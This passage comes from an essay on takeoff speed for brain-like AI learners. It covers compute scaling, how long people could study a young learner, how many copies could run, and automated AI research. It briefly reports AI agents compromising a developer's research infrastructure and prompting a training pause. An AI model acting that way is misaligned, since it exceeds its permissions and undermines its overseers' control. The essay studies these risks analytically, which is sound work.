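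Greenblatt also estimates how much extra computing it would take to get from skilled to strongly superhuman play. He places a skilled Go player two standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. He thinks AlphaZero gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing, so crossing the gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much. But for AI that is matching top humans, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gap would take

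$$10^{5.5/1.2} \approx 40{,}000$$

times as much computing. Whether that would delay anyone depends on how much the first skilled version used. The table gives the number of H100s needed to supply each increase without making the run longer.

| Increase in computing | Starting from ten H100s | Starting from 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 300 | 3 million |
| 300-fold | 3,000 | 30 million |
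| 40,000-fold | 400,000 | 4 billion |

If Byrnes is right that ten H100s could train an adult-level learner, the largest companies could supply even 40,000 times as much computing with the chips they have. If the first learner needed 100,000 H100s, its owners would have to wait for better algorithms or many more chips to get a similar increase. An abrupt arrival is therefore most likely if the algorithm is efficient from the start. Even then, extra computing might help less than it did in Go, because it doesn't shorten experiences that have to happen one after another.

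Moving quickly past human level is also easier in Go than in most other fields. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and every game had a clear winner. A brain-like learner that already knew what people know would often have to do slow experiments to learn more.

### A childhood to watch

The table shows how much time people would have with a young learner if it developed at an even pace from birth to age twenty.

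| Length of training | One year of development | Ages 13 to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 17 hours | 3.5 days |
| Seven months | 11 days | 53 days |
| Twenty years | 1 year | 5 years |

Even if training were short, engineers could save a copy of the learner at each stage and study it for as long as they liked. But they would have to choose to wait, whereas slow training would delay everyone, including the least careful developer. Byrnes thinks voluntary caution would gain months at best, and only if one group were far ahead of its rivals, kept the algorithm secret and willingly gave up its lead. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford the training once they know the algorithm.

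Outsiders might not see a childlike AI as a warning, because a system with a five-year-old's abilities would seem much less capable than any chatbot. As LLMs improve, a brain-like learner also has to do more to impress anyone, so it may be closer to superhuman by the time people notice. In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem nobody had solved. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. A new system that could do mathematics as well as a good undergraduate would have received little news coverage that month.

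Specialists would probably notice much earlier. Some researchers already study how much a network can learn from the amount of language a child hears. A network that learned to talk, ask questions and make plans from so little would astonish them, and they might warn the public or start a company.

Even careful observers could find it hard to predict the adult's motives. In *Children's Behavioral Styles at Age 3 Are Linked to Their Adult Personality Traits at Age 26* (2003), Avshalom Caspi and colleagues followed about 1,000 people from Dunedin, New Zealand. Restless, impulsive three-year-olds tended to become adults who were less agreeable and more easily upset. But these were average differences between groups, and a toddler's temperament is a poor guide to what a particular adult will do. Pet chimpanzees are a more worrying comparison, since many are affectionate when young and dangerous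 as adults.

The same motive can also have different effects when someone has more power. The desire for praise that leads a girl to show her father a drawing may, if strong enough, lead a scientist to invent data. A childhood could reveal some serious faults, such as pleasure in hurting playmates. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence, because a child has few chances to do great harm and usually has an adult nearby. Tests of ability have a similar problem. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later.

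Developers would then have to act on any warning they noticed. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company temporarily shut down a service used for training in July after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it put extra restrictions on a model called Astra. In the training OpenAI analysed, other models took up about 85% of the computing that Astra lost over the following week.

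OpenAI responded quickly to a clear incident, but a two-week pause is as long as the entire training period Byrnes expects, so a rival's brain-like learner could go from newborn to adult level in that time. If training took twenty years, the same pause would hardly matter. A company could stop for a year and still have most of the learner's development left to study.

### After the first adult

Once one AI had reached an adult's level, even if its training had been slow, the number of copies at work would depend mainly on the available hardware. The table assumes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, and uses the earlier estimates of how many of these GPUs one learner needs at human speed.

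| Size of the learner | GPUs per copy | Copies in one data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabytes (Byrnes) | 1 | 40,000 |
| 1 terabyte | 6 | 6,700 |
| 125 terabytes (Cannell) | 652 | 61 |

These are low estimates for the first few days, because identical copies can share the work of reading memory until they have learned different things. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies almost as soon as the first brain-like AI reaches human level. That would be much harder if Cannell's figure is right. Even 6,700 copies would be a large workforce to gain in a day, especially if they could all learn different professions.

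Hardware would also improve during a long training period. If engineers could move the trained AI to faster chips, it might run much faster at work than it had during training. Customers would still need time to decide what to trust it with. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, but many companies took much longer to change how they worked.

Slow training would also make early deployment more likely. A company halfway through a twenty-year training run would have ten more years of training to pay for. If the partly trained AI could do useful work, the company would probably sell access to it, and many people would then encounter the technology before it matched an adult. Byrnes expects little or no use of brain-like AI before it becomes superhuman, partly because he thinks training will be so cheap that developers won't need revenue to fund it. He also argues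 that engineers would do better to improve the AI than to prepare a product.

### Research by machines that already exist

In 2025, Byrnes expected LLMs to help with AI research only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. Coding agents have since become much more useful. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But people still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

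OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they assigned. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that public models are improving rapidly and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

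AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, so they might notice early if a brain-like AI's training was going wrong. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, which is closer to the work of making such an AI think faster. Agents can also write simulators and speed up slow programs, which could shorten the three to six years Byrnes allowed for engineering but wouldn't speed up real-world experience.

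OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If a thousand such researchers each worked at a person's pace and could divide the work perfectly, they would finish 30 person-years of research in 11 days. But they would still have to wait for training runs. As automation reduces *w*, the work on each design, the total time *A* approaches *nT*, the number of runs times the length of each. Testing ten designs in a row would take at least 20 weeks with two-week runs and nearly six years with seven-month runs, no matter how many researchers there were.
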